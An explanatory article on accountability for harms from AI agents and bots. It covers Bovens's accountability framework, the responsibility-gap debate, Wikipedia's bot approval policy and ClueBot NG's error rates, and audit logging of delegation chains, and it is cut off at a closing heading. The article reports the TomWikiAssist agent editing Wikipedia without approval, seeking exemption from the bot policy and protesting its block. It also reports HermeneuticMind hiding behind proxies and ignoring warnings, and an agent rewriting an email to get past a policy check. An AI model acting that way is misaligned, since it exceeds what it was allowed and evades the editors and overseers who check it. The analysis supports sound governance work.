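# Assigning accountability when many people and algorithms act together

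## What it means to be accountable when no one person acted

Accountability means making people answer for what they do. Courts, auditors, parliaments and employers usually start by finding the person who acted. But some harms result from many small actions, and no contributor controlled the outcome. For example, trading programs can react to one another and make a share price collapse, or a content filter and a hurried reviewer can together delete a post that broke no rule. AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools with little or no human approval of each step, create more such cases because one company's agents can deal directly with another's. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it. A multi-agent system is a group of agents whose actions affect one another, whether they have one owner or several.

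### A loss that nobody intended

In a hypothetical incident, a company runs a chain of clinics that use 450 test kits a week, at $20 a kit. The kits expire after thirteen weeks. A planning agent calculates how many kits the clinics need and is instructed to hold more stock whenever deliveries slow down. A purchasing agent immediately places an order for each request. The supplier's own program quotes longer delivery times as orders come in. Any order under $10,000 needs one click from either of two clerks, whose screen shows a single order and no running total.

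One Monday the planning agent requests 450 kits, a normal week's worth. The purchasing agent orders them, and the supplier's program raises its delivery quote from five days to nine. Slower delivery calls for more stock, so the planning agent requests another 450, and that order lengthens the quote again. By Wednesday evening the clerk on duty has approved 23 orders of $9,000 each, all within the limit. The company now owns 23 weeks' worth of kits that will keep for only 13 weeks, so it will have to throw away about $90,000 worth.

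It comes out afterwards that an accountant had warned the head of operations in the spring that the approval screen showed no total, and that the head of operations had put off the repair. The company had also just put a new director, nine days into the job, in charge of all its AI agents.

### Accountability as a relation

The definition that best fits this case comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences.

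Scholars disagree about that last condition, and some would require only reporting and debate. Bovens argued that the possibility of consequences, even if none are imposed, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He avoided the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish anybody may still obtain redress, and because a ruined reputation can hurt as much as a fine.

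The definition excludes much that is mistaken for accountability. If the clinic company publishes all 23 orders on a dashboard, it provides the transparency a forum needs, but no particular body has to read the dashboard or ask anyone about it. A spending cap on the purchasing agent would be a sensible form of control, but it would take effect without anyone explaining anything.

### Four questions

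A forum that looks into the test kits has four questions to answer: who caused the loss, who did wrong, who must explain it, and who must pay. In everyday speech, people ask all four as "who is responsible?", but in this incident each has a different answer.

Cause is the broadest. The usual test is whether an act was a but-for cause, meaning that the outcome would not have happened without it. The planning agent's requests, the purchasing agent's orders and the supplier's lengthening quotes all pass, because removing any one of them would stop the loop. The clerk's clicks are causes too, though the second clerk complicates their case. But being a cause settles very little about accountability. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, borrows the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between being one causal factor among many and being the factor that people cite as "the cause".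 Choosing which factor to cite requires a judgement about what we had a right to expect of each person, and formal measures of how much each party contributed do not supply that judgement.

Causing harm is wrongdoing only if the person was also at fault. Thompson's test is whether the person could have done otherwise, and the main excuses are ignorance and compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse when it is deliberate or negligent, and an executive can be at fault without having foreseen the particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable. The head of operations was much more clearly at fault than anyone else in the case, having had a written warning, the authority to act on it and several months to do so.

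The duty to explain comes with a person's position. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that the accountable actor may be someone who is not directly responsible for the harm but is designated by a rule because of their place in the hierarchy or their ability to explain. Here that person is the new director, who did nothing wrong but must still go before the board. The supplier should also explain its delivery quotes, but the clinic company's board cannot compel it to. Unless a contract or a regulator provides that power, the supplier's half of the loop will go unexplained.

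Payment follows a separate rule. The orders were valid, so the company owes the supplier $207,000 and absorbs the waste. Cooper and colleagues distinguish the accountable party, who answers for the harm, from the liable party, who compensates for it. Under strict liability, the law can require compensation without proof of fault, which shifts the loss from the victim to whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often conflate responsibility with liability. This matters because once somebody has paid, the pressure to find out what happened tends to drop.

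### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. The usual responses were to blame whoever was at the top or to blame the group as a whole. Thompson thought both distorted the idea of responsibility, and argued for judging individuals by what they caused and what they chose.

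Bovens describes four ways a forum can hold an organisation or its members to account. It can treat the organisation as a single body, so that it doesn't have to identify the individuals responsible. It can call the head, who answers for everyone and then deals with subordinates internally. It can pick any member and hold them responsible for everything the organisation did, which is quick but usually unjust. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which needs the most evidence but which Bovens considers morally the most adequate option.

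Thompson argues that individuals can be held responsible more often than people expect, provided that forums stop accepting bad excuses. The clerk can truthfully say that the other clerk would have approved the same orders. But the other clerk could say the same, and if the excuse works for one it works for both, leaving nobody accountable for the approvals. Such outcomes are overdetermined, meaning that they have more causes than they need, so removing any one changes nothing. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary without any other sufficient act to replace it.

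He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly enough to trace it to one person. No one person caused the $90,000 of expired kits, but someone did leave the approval screen without a running total after a warning.

Even so, the damage in a real disaster can exceed the sum of every individual fault that anyone can find, some of which may be as small as putting off a screen repair. Thompson proposes appointing people in advance to monitor the organisation's design and get it changed, so that next time there is somebody to blame for leaving it alone. They need to be independent of those they oversee and to know closely how the organisation works. He admits that these requirements conflict, since the best information tends to come from friends on the inside.

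Software makes this worse. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which she and her co-authors revisited in the paper by Cooper and colleagues. The first barrier is many hands, which arises at several levels in computing. No one in a software firm makes all the development decisions, separate teams write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault. Machine learning adds ready-made models that people outside the firm trained for general use.

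The remaining barriers are closer to excuses, and all of them could easily come up in the week after the test-kit orders. The supplier calls the runaway quotes a bug, as if bugs were unavoidable. (The statistical version of this excuse is harder to rebut, because the makers of a tumour detector that is 94% accurate can present each missed tumour as part of the expected 6%.) The clinic company blames the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The supplier's terms of service disclaim all liability for a program that the supplier claims to own in full.

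### Is there a responsibility gap?

Blaming the computer has become easier now that companies call their systems autonomous. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object that engineers use "autonomous" for a program that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers since Kant have used it for a being that can give itself moral law. Confusing the two meanings obscures the people who set the permissions, ran the training and approved the deployment, and Medsker and Virmani hold that there are always such people.

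Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines learn, sometimes nobody has enough control over them to be fairly blamed for what they do. Ordinarily, the operator is responsible for the results if a machine works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible if it does not. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is to blame, unless the candle exploded. This rule is fair because the maker transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. But suppose a lift that adjusts itself to a building's traffic strands an executive for half an hour, and her firm loses a lot of money because she misses a meeting. Neither the maker nor the building's owner could have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for cases like this, where a machine does harm and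 no human meets the usual conditions for blame. Society could either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap.

Matthias's own examples soften the claim somewhat. He says that when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society absorbs the cost, so harm without a culprit is not new. He also concedes in a footnote that the lift's maker might be at fault for selling it without adequate warnings. That moves the fault from what the machine did to the decision to put it into service, which someone has usually signed off on.

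Daniel Tigard replied in 2021, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, that technology opens no special gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. Either we can trace the harm to a human, who must answer for it, or we can't, and it was a mistake to demand a culprit, because a machine is not an appropriate target for blame. In his view, existing practices can be extended to cover the new cases. In a passage quoted in *Mele's Digital Zygote*, he suggests that we take retrospective measures toward designers, programmers or users, or adopt forward-looking aims in our dealings with the technology itself. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

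Critics mostly object to stretching accountability to cover these cases. *Mele's Digital Zygote* asks how measures against designers could track the harm a network did when nobody can see inside it, and adds that debugging a faulty product does not deter a firm from releasing another unsafe one. *Find the Gap* shares Tigard's view that people hold one another responsible all the time despite gaps in knowledge and control, but objects that he never shows what justifies the practice. By contrast, *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) presents a theorem that, in its formal model, once the autonomy of AI agents passes a computable threshold, not every outcome can have someone who was involved enough, and knew enough, to bear responsibility for it.

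This dispute matters less to anyone running an inquiry than its participants suggest. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* observes, Matthias described a gap in moral culpability, which concerns who did wrong. Even if he is right and the theorem's model fits the real world, a company can still appoint a person to explain and a statute can still name a party to pay, as the nine-day director and the strict-liability rule show. Neither arrangement requires that the person caused the harm or saw it coming. Tigard is right that the practices can be extended, but someone has to extend them. A victim gains little from hearing that the demand for a culprit was ill-founded if nobody has arranged for anyone to explain or to pay.

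The test kits are not a good example of a responsibility gap either, because both stock rules were fixed and anyone who had compared them could have predicted the loop. Nobody had compared them, which makes this a plain case of the problem of many hands.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

When nobody has settled these questions beforehand, blame often falls on a person who had little control over the automated system involved. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. Elish drew the idea from real accidents, including the partial nuclear meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, and does not claim that the people involved were blameless. The plant's operators did make the accident worse, but they were working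 with instruments that gave misleading readings.

The clerk is in the same position. The phrase "human error in purchasing approval" in a memo would be accurate, since the clerk did approve 23 orders, but it would leave out that the screen gave the clerk no way to know there were 23. A forum can guard against such omissions by asking what each person it means to blame could see at the time and what they could change.

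Medsker and Virmani's article on AIhub adds that such people also prevent most failures by quietly correcting errors, and that the AI then gets the credit. If the clerk had spent the spring catching duplicate orders, the company would probably have called its agents reliable.

### When every part works and the whole does not

No component in the test-kit incident malfunctioned. A system as a whole is misaligned when its results depart from what its owners or the public want, even if each part works as specified. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives an example from fraud detection. A model scores a payment at 0.72, but a separate rule sends only payments scoring 0.75 or higher to a human reviewer, so the payment goes through and later proves fraudulent. The model's score may have been sensible, and the rule worked as written. Different teams often own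 the model and the rule, so the failure falls between them.

Owners and the public may want different things, and so may two owners. A forum should therefore say at the outset whose wishes it is judging the system against, or the parties will argue from different standards.

With AI agents, the number of parties who might be to blame grows quickly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes responsibility spreading across owners, users and designers once agents trigger one another's behaviour. The paper does not choose among the candidates, who include the agent that carried out a request and the developers who let that agent run any command on a computer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is more hopeful, because company law already treats a firm as one party for what its employees do together.

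Solozobov's broader complaint is that organisations which comply with every formal rule often cannot reconstruct what happened after a failure. By then it is too late to start keeping records. The work therefore begins before any harm does, and it has an order, because each task relies on what the earlier ones produced:

1. **Prepare.** Name an operator for every agent, and keep an audit trail: a time-ordered record of who did what, complete enough to reconstruct events.
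2. **Detect.** Watch the quantities that belong to no single component, such as total kits on order.
3. **Stop.** Halt the activity before the loss grows, if possible with a circuit breaker, a rule that halts it automatically when some measure passes a limit.
4. **Reconstruct.** Put the records of all the parties, the supplier included, into one sequence.
5. **Attribute.** Work out which acts made a difference to the outcome, and how much.
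6. **Assign.** Decide who did wrong, who must explain and to which forum, and who must pay.
7. **Correct.** Return what kits the supplier will take back, put a running total on the clerks' screen, and change the stock rule so that a slow delivery quote can no longer set off another order.

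## How Wikipedia makes a named operator answer for each bot

Volunteers on the English Wikipedia decide who will answer for a bot before they let it edit articles. A bot there is a program that edits pages without a human decision at each step. Bots rename categories, archive old discussions and remove vandalism. The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's bot policy sets a high standard for bots because they can work far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and a faulty bot can cause severe disruption.

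### From request to repair

Each bot needs its own account. The account's name must show what the bot does or whose it is, and usually ends in "Bot", so that readers of a page's history can tell that a program made the change. The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. The operator may use a pseudonym, since the rule calls for an account that other editors can write to and whose past conduct they can look up. The operator must deal with any questions about the bot, and should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about it.

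The operator then files a request for approval, which covers a particular task and not the bot in general. The request must state precisely what the bot will do, whether a person assists it, how often it runs and how fast. The operator also has to show that the task is harmless and useful and that other editors agree to it, usually by linking to the discussion where they did. Operators should be editors in good standing with experience of the kind of work they want to automate, so newcomers are unlikely to be approved. After approval, someone whose bot archives one project's discussions may change how old a thread must be before the bot archives it, but should normally make another request before starting on a second project's page.

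Requests go to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of volunteers with programming experience approved by the wider community. A member normally authorises a short trial and sets its terms, though the group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks. The operator checks the trial edits and repairs any mistakes, while other editors watch, ask questions and object. The group then approves or declines the task, and the discussion goes into a public archive. After approval, a volunteer with the power to assign user rights marks the account as a bot. This mark hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so fewer people will be watching to catch mistakes that a careless trial missed.

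By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval to go faster. That still allows 28,800 edits a day, far more than one person could read. A bot should also run slowly enough for people to review its edits when they need to, which probably protects articles more than the numerical limit does. This applies to work that can wait, such as renaming categories, but not to the most urgent tasks, such as removing vandalism.

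If a bot misbehaves, editors should first try the stop button that many operators provide, and then talk to the operator. In urgent cases they can ask for a block on a noticeboard right away. Administrators are experienced editors whom the community trusts to block accounts and delete pages. Any one of them may block a bot that runs without approval or breaks the terms of its approval, without waiting for a ruling from the Bot Approvals Group. The operator must then repair the damage.

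In Bovens's terms, the operator is an actor who faces several forums. The Bot Approvals Group can withdraw permission for a task but has no authority over the operator's behaviour, which is handled through Wikipedia's ordinary dispute procedures. Editors can reopen an old approval if they no longer want the task done. Dividing authority this way could easily leave each forum waiting for another to act, but any administrator can block the bot at once, without agreement about who was at fault.

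Two further rules, which matter to anyone copying the scheme for AI agents, stop people from using a bot to gain authority or conceal their role. A bot with an administrator's powers must belong to an administrator, and if the community removes that person's powers, the bot normally loses them too. When an editor directs someone else's bot to make a change, the bot's operator must verify who gave the instruction, using a check that is hard to fake, and make sure the public record names that person.

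### Why naming the operator first is enough

The arrangement works largely because Wikipedia keeps a public record of every change, including the account that made it and the time, and lets almost anyone restore the earlier version. Finding out which bot damaged an article takes a minute, and undoing the damage often takes less. The clinic company in the test-kit case had neither a record that everyone could read nor an easy way to undo an order.

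Under this policy, Wikipedia's volunteers also do not need to settle the argument over responsibility gaps to get an article repaired, because anyone who runs a bot takes on the duty to answer for it and repair its damage. Whether the operator was careless may affect what happens to them, but they must repair the damage either way.

If rapid, large-scale edits go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would not make, the editing must stop or the account may be blocked. The same rule applies to a bot, a person using a script and a person typing very fast, so editors do not have to prove that a program was at work.

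Approval examines bots one at a time, so it can miss two approved bots that revert each other. But the public record also lets people and programs act together without anyone being in charge. *The Work of Sustaining Order in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Ribes, 2010) traces how one vandal was banned. A bot and several editors reverted the vandal's changes and left warnings on the vandal's talk page. Most of the editors used software that queued suspicious edits, and the tools set the severity of each new warning based on the earlier ones. By the time an administrator considered a block, the page held a record of warnings, graded by severity, that no single participant had put together.

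This is another case of many hands, but here each contribution was signed. The administrator could check every warning against the edit that prompted it, and made the final decision under their own name. However, a mistaken warning stays on the page and counts against the person next time.

### ClueBot NG and the price of catching vandals

Wikipedia's policy generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling, because operators can rarely foresee every case where the bot would be wrong. It makes an exception for bots that remove vandalism, if the community has accepted their false-positive rate. ClueBot NG, which began a trial run in 2010 and was still running in June 2024, relies on this exception.

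A neural network, trained on edits that people had sorted into vandalism and honest work, gives each new edit a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, the bot reverts the edit and warns the editor. The operators choose what share of good edits they will accept being wrongly reverted, then calculate the threshold from human-checked edits that they kept out of the training. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot's public page, a rate of 0.1% lets it catch about 40% of vandalism. At the older setting of 0.25%, it caught about 55%. Earlier bots, which used lists of bad words and simple rules, caught 5% to 10%.

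The setting changed because editors argued about it in public, and Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) records the argument. The operators had first let the bot wrongly revert 0.5% of good edits, and soon halved that to 0.25%. An editor called Stepheng3, who had reviewed hundreds of the bot's edits, objected that even 0.25% was worse than it sounded. If 10% of edits are vandalism and the bot catches 60% of them, it correctly reverts 60 out of every 1,000 edits. It also wrongly reverts 0.25% of the 900 good edits, or 2.25, so 3.6% of its 62.25 reverts are mistakes. At 2,500 reverts a day, it would revert 90 good edits daily.

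Both numbers are right, but they measure different things. The operators' 0.25% is the chance that a good edit is reverted, while Stepheng3's 3.6% is the chance that a revert was wrong, which is how editors would judge a human patroller. A community that agrees to a "false-positive rate" without asking which one it is may agree to something it does not want.

After more objections, the operators raised the threshold on 29 November 2010. At the new threshold, the bot would have reverted none of the 963 good edits in their test set, and they estimated that it would wrongly revert roughly 0.1% of good edits. That was thin evidence, because zero errors in 963 is also compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true rate of about 0.3%. Even if 0.1% was right, one revert in 45 would be a mistake, assuming the bot caught 40% of vandalism and vandalism was as common as Stepheng3 assumed. On those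 figures, the share of reverts that were mistaken fell by only about two-fifths, while the share of good edits reverted fell by three-fifths. The operators pointed out that extra filters, applied after the network scores an edit, remove some of these errors.

Most of the errors that remain fall on newcomers, because the same filters keep the bot from reverting editors who are on a whitelist or who have enough edits and few enough warnings. Stepheng3 thought that people whose first contribution was removed within three seconds were unlikely to return. The operators answered that nobody had shown this, and that the time saved for human patrollers justified the errors. One wrongly reverted editor wrote that the warning did not make clear they could redo the edit, and that they had not reported the mistake because the procedure was daunting. An operator replied that an earlier warning had probably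 contributed to the error.

Redoing the edit usually works, because the bot does not normally revert the same person on the same page twice in a day. But an operator must ordinarily repair what a bot breaks, and here the editor who was wrongly reverted has to do it, and has to know that it is possible. That may be reasonable when the repair takes a few seconds, but it would be a poor precedent for a system that closes accounts or refuses payments.

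The trial also changed what the operators had to explain. Peter Karlsen, another critic, noted that volunteers examine and answer every error report about Wikipedia's edit filter, a set of rules that can stop an edit before it appears. ClueBot NG's operators said they had no time to do the same and that it would achieve little, since a neural network often has no single fault to correct. Instead, they sent the reports to volunteers for classification. In effect, they offered to answer for the bot's error rate rather than for each mistake. That is a reasonable form of accountability for a statistical system if somebody keeps checking the rate.

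In *What is the monthly edit rate of ClueBot NG?*, an inquiry for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, Samwalton9-WMF (2023) found that ClueBot NG made 1,500 to 2,500 reverts a day until early 2013. It made 65 a day in August 2022, and 150 to 200 a day between that September and June 2023. DamianZaremba, its main maintainer by then, knew of no change to the model or the thresholds since the bot's approval. He suspected that the drop came from limits on the server, where part of the program had restarted 17,751 times in 96 days.

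The share of the bot's reverts that somebody later undid had halved, from about 16% to about 8%, and he could not explain that either. This share can't be treated as an error rate, because vandals may be undoing the reverts themselves. That caution comes from a Wikimedia Foundation study of anti-vandalism bots in several languages, which found an average of 10%.

The named operator met the scheme's requirements by replying in public, in detail and within days. But he was a volunteer with little time to spare before December, he hadn't written the detection engine, and he didn't know the answers to several questions. Naming an operator guarantees that there is someone to ask, but that person may not understand the system, particularly once its original developers have handed it on.

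### An agent that nobody had approved

The TomWikiAssist account went through none of these steps. It began editing articles on AI safety and forecasting in the first week of March 2026, according to *TomWikiAssist*, a post on The Wikipedian, a long-running blog about Wikipedia. It also created several articles, including one on Long Bets. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the prose as machine-generated and flagged it on 6 March. The account disclosed only afterwards that it was an AI agent, built on Anthropic's model Claude and on OpenClaw, software that lets a model act by itself. It added a notice to its user page promising to "take responsibility for verifying the accuracy and sourcing" of its work. An administrator blocked it as an unapproved bot.

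Accounts of the agent's activity conflict, and none of the main ones gives a total number of edits. A post on its own blog, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), dated 12 March, describes editing "at scale" and calls the block fair. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes another passage from the blog that mentions weeks of editing, which is hard to reconcile with a start in March. The Wikipedian reports that the agent kept to a human pace and volume. If so, the limit of twenty edits a minute would not have caught the agent, which volunteers discovered by reading new articles.

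Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026), in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*, a roundup in Wikipedia's community newspaper, describe this as the first block of a self-proclaimed AI agent. They add that the account sought exemption from the bot policy, arguing that an AI agent is more than a bot. The argument fails because the policy covers every degree of automation. It treats a bot as a program that needs no further human decisions once launched, and an agent that also picks its own articles relies on human decisions even less.

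The agent was right, though, that it did not fit the procedure well. Its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026). A request for approval must say precisely what a bot will do, and it is hard to see how anyone could run a trial of that instruction. The Bot Approvals Group could hardly have approved TomWikiAssist as it was, but it might have approved an agent with a narrow job, such as checking whether cited pages still exist.

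### Questioning the wrong party

A few days after the block, the administrator who had imposed it asked on the account's talk page what the agent was for. The agent answered at length and volunteered the full name of its supposed operator. The administrator also asked whether this person had told it to edit Wikipedia or whether it had decided to by itself. According to TomWikiAssist, the agent replied that the operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that he had not reviewed them before they appeared.

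Under the policy, an operator is responsible for everything the bot account does. How closely the operator supervised it was a natural question, but the answer affects only how much he was at fault.

Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's real identity, and the editors could not tell whether the personal name the agent gave was real or made up. The name also did not quite meet the policy's requirement. ClueBot NG's early operators argued their case under usernames, which was sufficient because those accounts had a reputation and could be blocked. Here, nobody replied to messages under the name. One editor emailed the account to ask whether the operator was there and got no answer.

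Editors also tried twice to disable the agent by technical means. The first attempt apparently worked, but the second did not. The agent then posted a complaint on its talk page, accusing an editor of incivility and harassment and asking someone uninvolved to take the matter to a noticeboard, which it could not do itself while blocked. Soon afterwards it could no longer edit even that page. The accused editor looked through the agent's published code and, The Wikipedian reports, found evidence that the operator had changed it between the two attempts. If so, the operator was following events closely enough to intervene but still left the agent to do the explaining, which the rule against answering through a bot account is meant to prevent.

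The operator eventually spoke, but to the news site 404 Media. Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial software firm Covexent, said that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, which, as Gizmodo observes, makes its indignant blog posts look less spontaneous.

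Explaining oneself to a journalist is not accountability in Bovens's sense, because a journalist cannot impose consequences. Wikipedia's volunteers could not impose much either. An established bot operator who loses the community's trust may lose years of standing and the right to run other bots, but if Jacobs had no other account on the site, the block took away only the agent's access. The harm was slight, and The Wikipedian judged the Long Bets article competent and thought the affair had produced more drama than damage. Such a weak sanction would have mattered much more if the edits had been libellous.

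### What happens when nobody discloses

TomWikiAssist admitted to being an AI agent, but a second suspected agent, an account called HermeneuticMind, did not. Editors reported it on 19 March for making machine-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It connected through residential proxies, which hide the source of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. Administrators blocked the account, and it did not argue. The block stopped the edits, but because the operator was unknown, editors had nobody to question or to make repair the articles. An identifier attached to the agent itself might let editors trace the operator, if the operator could not leave it off.

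The following day, editors adopted a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. TomWikiAssist had broken a different rule. When that agent was writing, the guideline in force dated from November 2025 and ruled out only new articles generated from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025). The new version also covers existing articles. *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints* (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026) lists its two exceptions, which allow editors to use a model to copy-edit their own text or to help translate an article from another language's Wikipedia.

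*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors, and Quartz reports a vote of 40 to 2, which is consistent with that count. Calling it a vote is imprecise, because Wikipedia's editors decide such questions by consensus, and a Wikimedia Foundation spokesperson told Gizmodo that they had done so here.

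The guideline is useful because it makes bad edits easier to remove, though it does not help anyone find an operator. An editor who wants to remove a passage no longer has to show that it is wrong if they can show that a model wrote it. Reverting an edit takes a click, but deciding whether to revert a fluent paragraph with plausible citations means reading the sources, and an agent can produce such paragraphs faster than volunteers can check them. The guideline's proposer told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* includes a similar complaint, that a growing number of reports about language models was overwhelming editors.

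Czarking0, Mitchsavl and Barkeep49 (2026) report in *Again and Again* that editors went further in August 2026, amending the criteria for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion, to cover "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". They also added technical indicators of what counts as unambiguous. Editors can once again quickly remove pages that show these signs. But if an undeclared agent writes well enough to pass for a person, volunteers still have to check its work line by line, and they have no operator to hold accountable.

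## Keeping records that trace an action through a chain of AI agents

On Wikipedia, a bot's edit leads to its account, and the account leads to its operator. That path gets longer when a company runs several AI agents. One agent divides a task among others, those agents call tools, and the program that sends a message or places an order may be four steps away from the person who made the request. The sequence from the person's instruction through each agent and tool to the final action is the delegation chain.

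### A log that stops at the last call

Suppose the clinic company has a second incident. A manager asks a coordinating agent to remind patients about missed appointments. The coordinating agent has a records agent look up the patients, checks the calendar, saves a list and adds the reminders to its own to-do list. An hour later, it passes the reminders to a messaging agent. Because some patients do not speak English, the messaging agent picks a translation add-on made by another firm. The add-on sends the patients' names and the reasons for their appointments to an outside translation service. A patient finds out and complains.

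The company's log has one line about this, showing that the add-on made a successful call to the service at 14:06. An auditor can tell from it that data left the company, but can't connect the call to the messaging agent, the coordinating agent or the manager. The coordinating agent had passed on full patient records when names and dates would have been enough, and the add-on translated what it received. Because the log doesn't show this, the company will probably blame the firm that made the add-on.

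In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern, in which the log records which agent made the final call but not which agent set the task. They argue that nobody can hold an agent system to account unless its records let an auditor reconstruct what happened, check it against the rules and work out who was responsible.

### What each entry should hold

To trace the 14:06 call back to the manager, the auditor needs seven facts about each step, most of which are easy to record badly: which agent acted, who owns it, what authority it had, which task it was doing and who set that task, what it had read, who approved the step, and which model version it was running.

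The log has to identify the specific running copy of an agent. A common shortcut is to record a hash of the model, which is a short fingerprint computed from the model's files. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that all agents of the same release share this hash, so it cannot distinguish between them. The log should still include the hash as the model version, because an auditor needs to know which release to use when rerunning the task.

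Agents that share accounts are hard to trace to an owner. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes agents that act through a service account belonging to several people or to nobody. Other agents serve many users, and the log does not show which user each task was for. The framework recommends giving every agent its own credentials and a named owner, and notes that mature standards for this already exist. A company that cannot trace its agents to their owners has therefore usually not applied those standards.

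The entry for authority should show what the agent was allowed to do at the moment it acted. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 partway through several days of negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above the new limit. If the log held only the permission from the first day, the purchase would look authorised.

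Records of approvals should also show what led up to them. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, rewrites it after a policy check blocks it, and then gets a person's approval. An auditor who saw only the final email could not tell whether it was an ordinary approved message or an attempt to get round the check. For the test kits, a useful approval record would also have included what the clerk's screen showed.

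An agent may treat any text it reads as an instruction, including a web page or a stranger's email. Without a record of what the agent read, an auditor cannot tell whether its owner or an outsider steered it.

Nian and colleagues prove that if a software-checkable rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. Suppose the clinic company's rule is that patient data may leave only with a manager's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, the verdict on every outgoing call is "undecidable".

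### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log supports tracing. Both count only the actions that whoever deploys the system considers relevant. For each relevant action *s*, the true chain ρ(*s*) lists everyone and everything responsible, from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. The recovered chain ρ̂(*s*) is the longest unbroken part of that list that the log supports, starting from the first entry. Vertical bars mean length, and *N* is the number of relevant actions.

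Attribution Completeness = (number of actions for which |ρ̂(*s*)| = |ρ(*s*)|) ÷ *N*

Attribution Chain Depth = (sum of |ρ̂(*s*)| over all the actions) ÷ *N*

Attribution Completeness is the share of actions that an auditor can trace all the way back, and Attribution Chain Depth is the average number of links the auditor can recover. If there were no relevant actions, completeness is 1 and depth is 0 by convention.

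Suppose the clinic company counts every action that touched patient data. The log traces the first three actions fully. It shows that the coordinating agent called the messaging agent, but not whose instruction was behind the to-do list. Its only record of the add-on is the line at 14:06.

| Action | True chain | True length | Recovered length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up patients | records agent, coordinating agent, manager | 3 | 3 |
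| Check the calendar | coordinating agent, manager | 2 | 2 |
| Save the list | coordinating agent, manager | 2 | 2 |
| Send details for translation | add-on, messaging agent, coordinating agent, manager | 4 | 1 |
| Text the patients | messaging agent, coordinating agent, manager | 3 | 2 |

Three of the five chains are complete, so Attribution Completeness is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. The recovered lengths add up to 10, so Attribution Chain Depth is 10 ÷ 5 = 2.0. The true average is 14 ÷ 5 = 2.8.

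Fixing a gap in the records can raise depth without raising completeness. If the add-on's entry had recorded which task it belonged to, the auditor could have followed it to the messaging agent and then to the coordinating agent. Depth would rise to 2.4, but completeness would stay at 0.6 because the trail would still not reach the manager. If the to-do list had also recorded who set each item, both broken chains would be complete, raising completeness to 1 and depth to 2.8.

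Depth means little on its own, because a simpler system in which every chain has two links, both recorded, would also have a depth of 2.0. Completeness has a different weakness, which is that it gives every action the same weight. Here the log is least complete for the one action that a patient complained about. That pattern is likely to be common, because long chains have more links that can go unrecorded. A company would do well to report completeness separately for actions that could do serious harm.

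Both calculations also require the true chain, which a company with poor logs does not have. In practice, it can stage some tasks whose chains are known in advance and check how much of each chain it can recover from the log. Nian and colleagues do not say what score is good enough, and they have not yet tried their full set of measures on a single working system.

Some incidents also don't follow a chain, such as the test-kit loop, in which orders and quotes drove each other. For these, Nian and colleagues replace the chain with a network. Each link means that one component's output affected another's action, and the auditor tries to recover the relevant part of the network.

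### Why the agent should not write its own log

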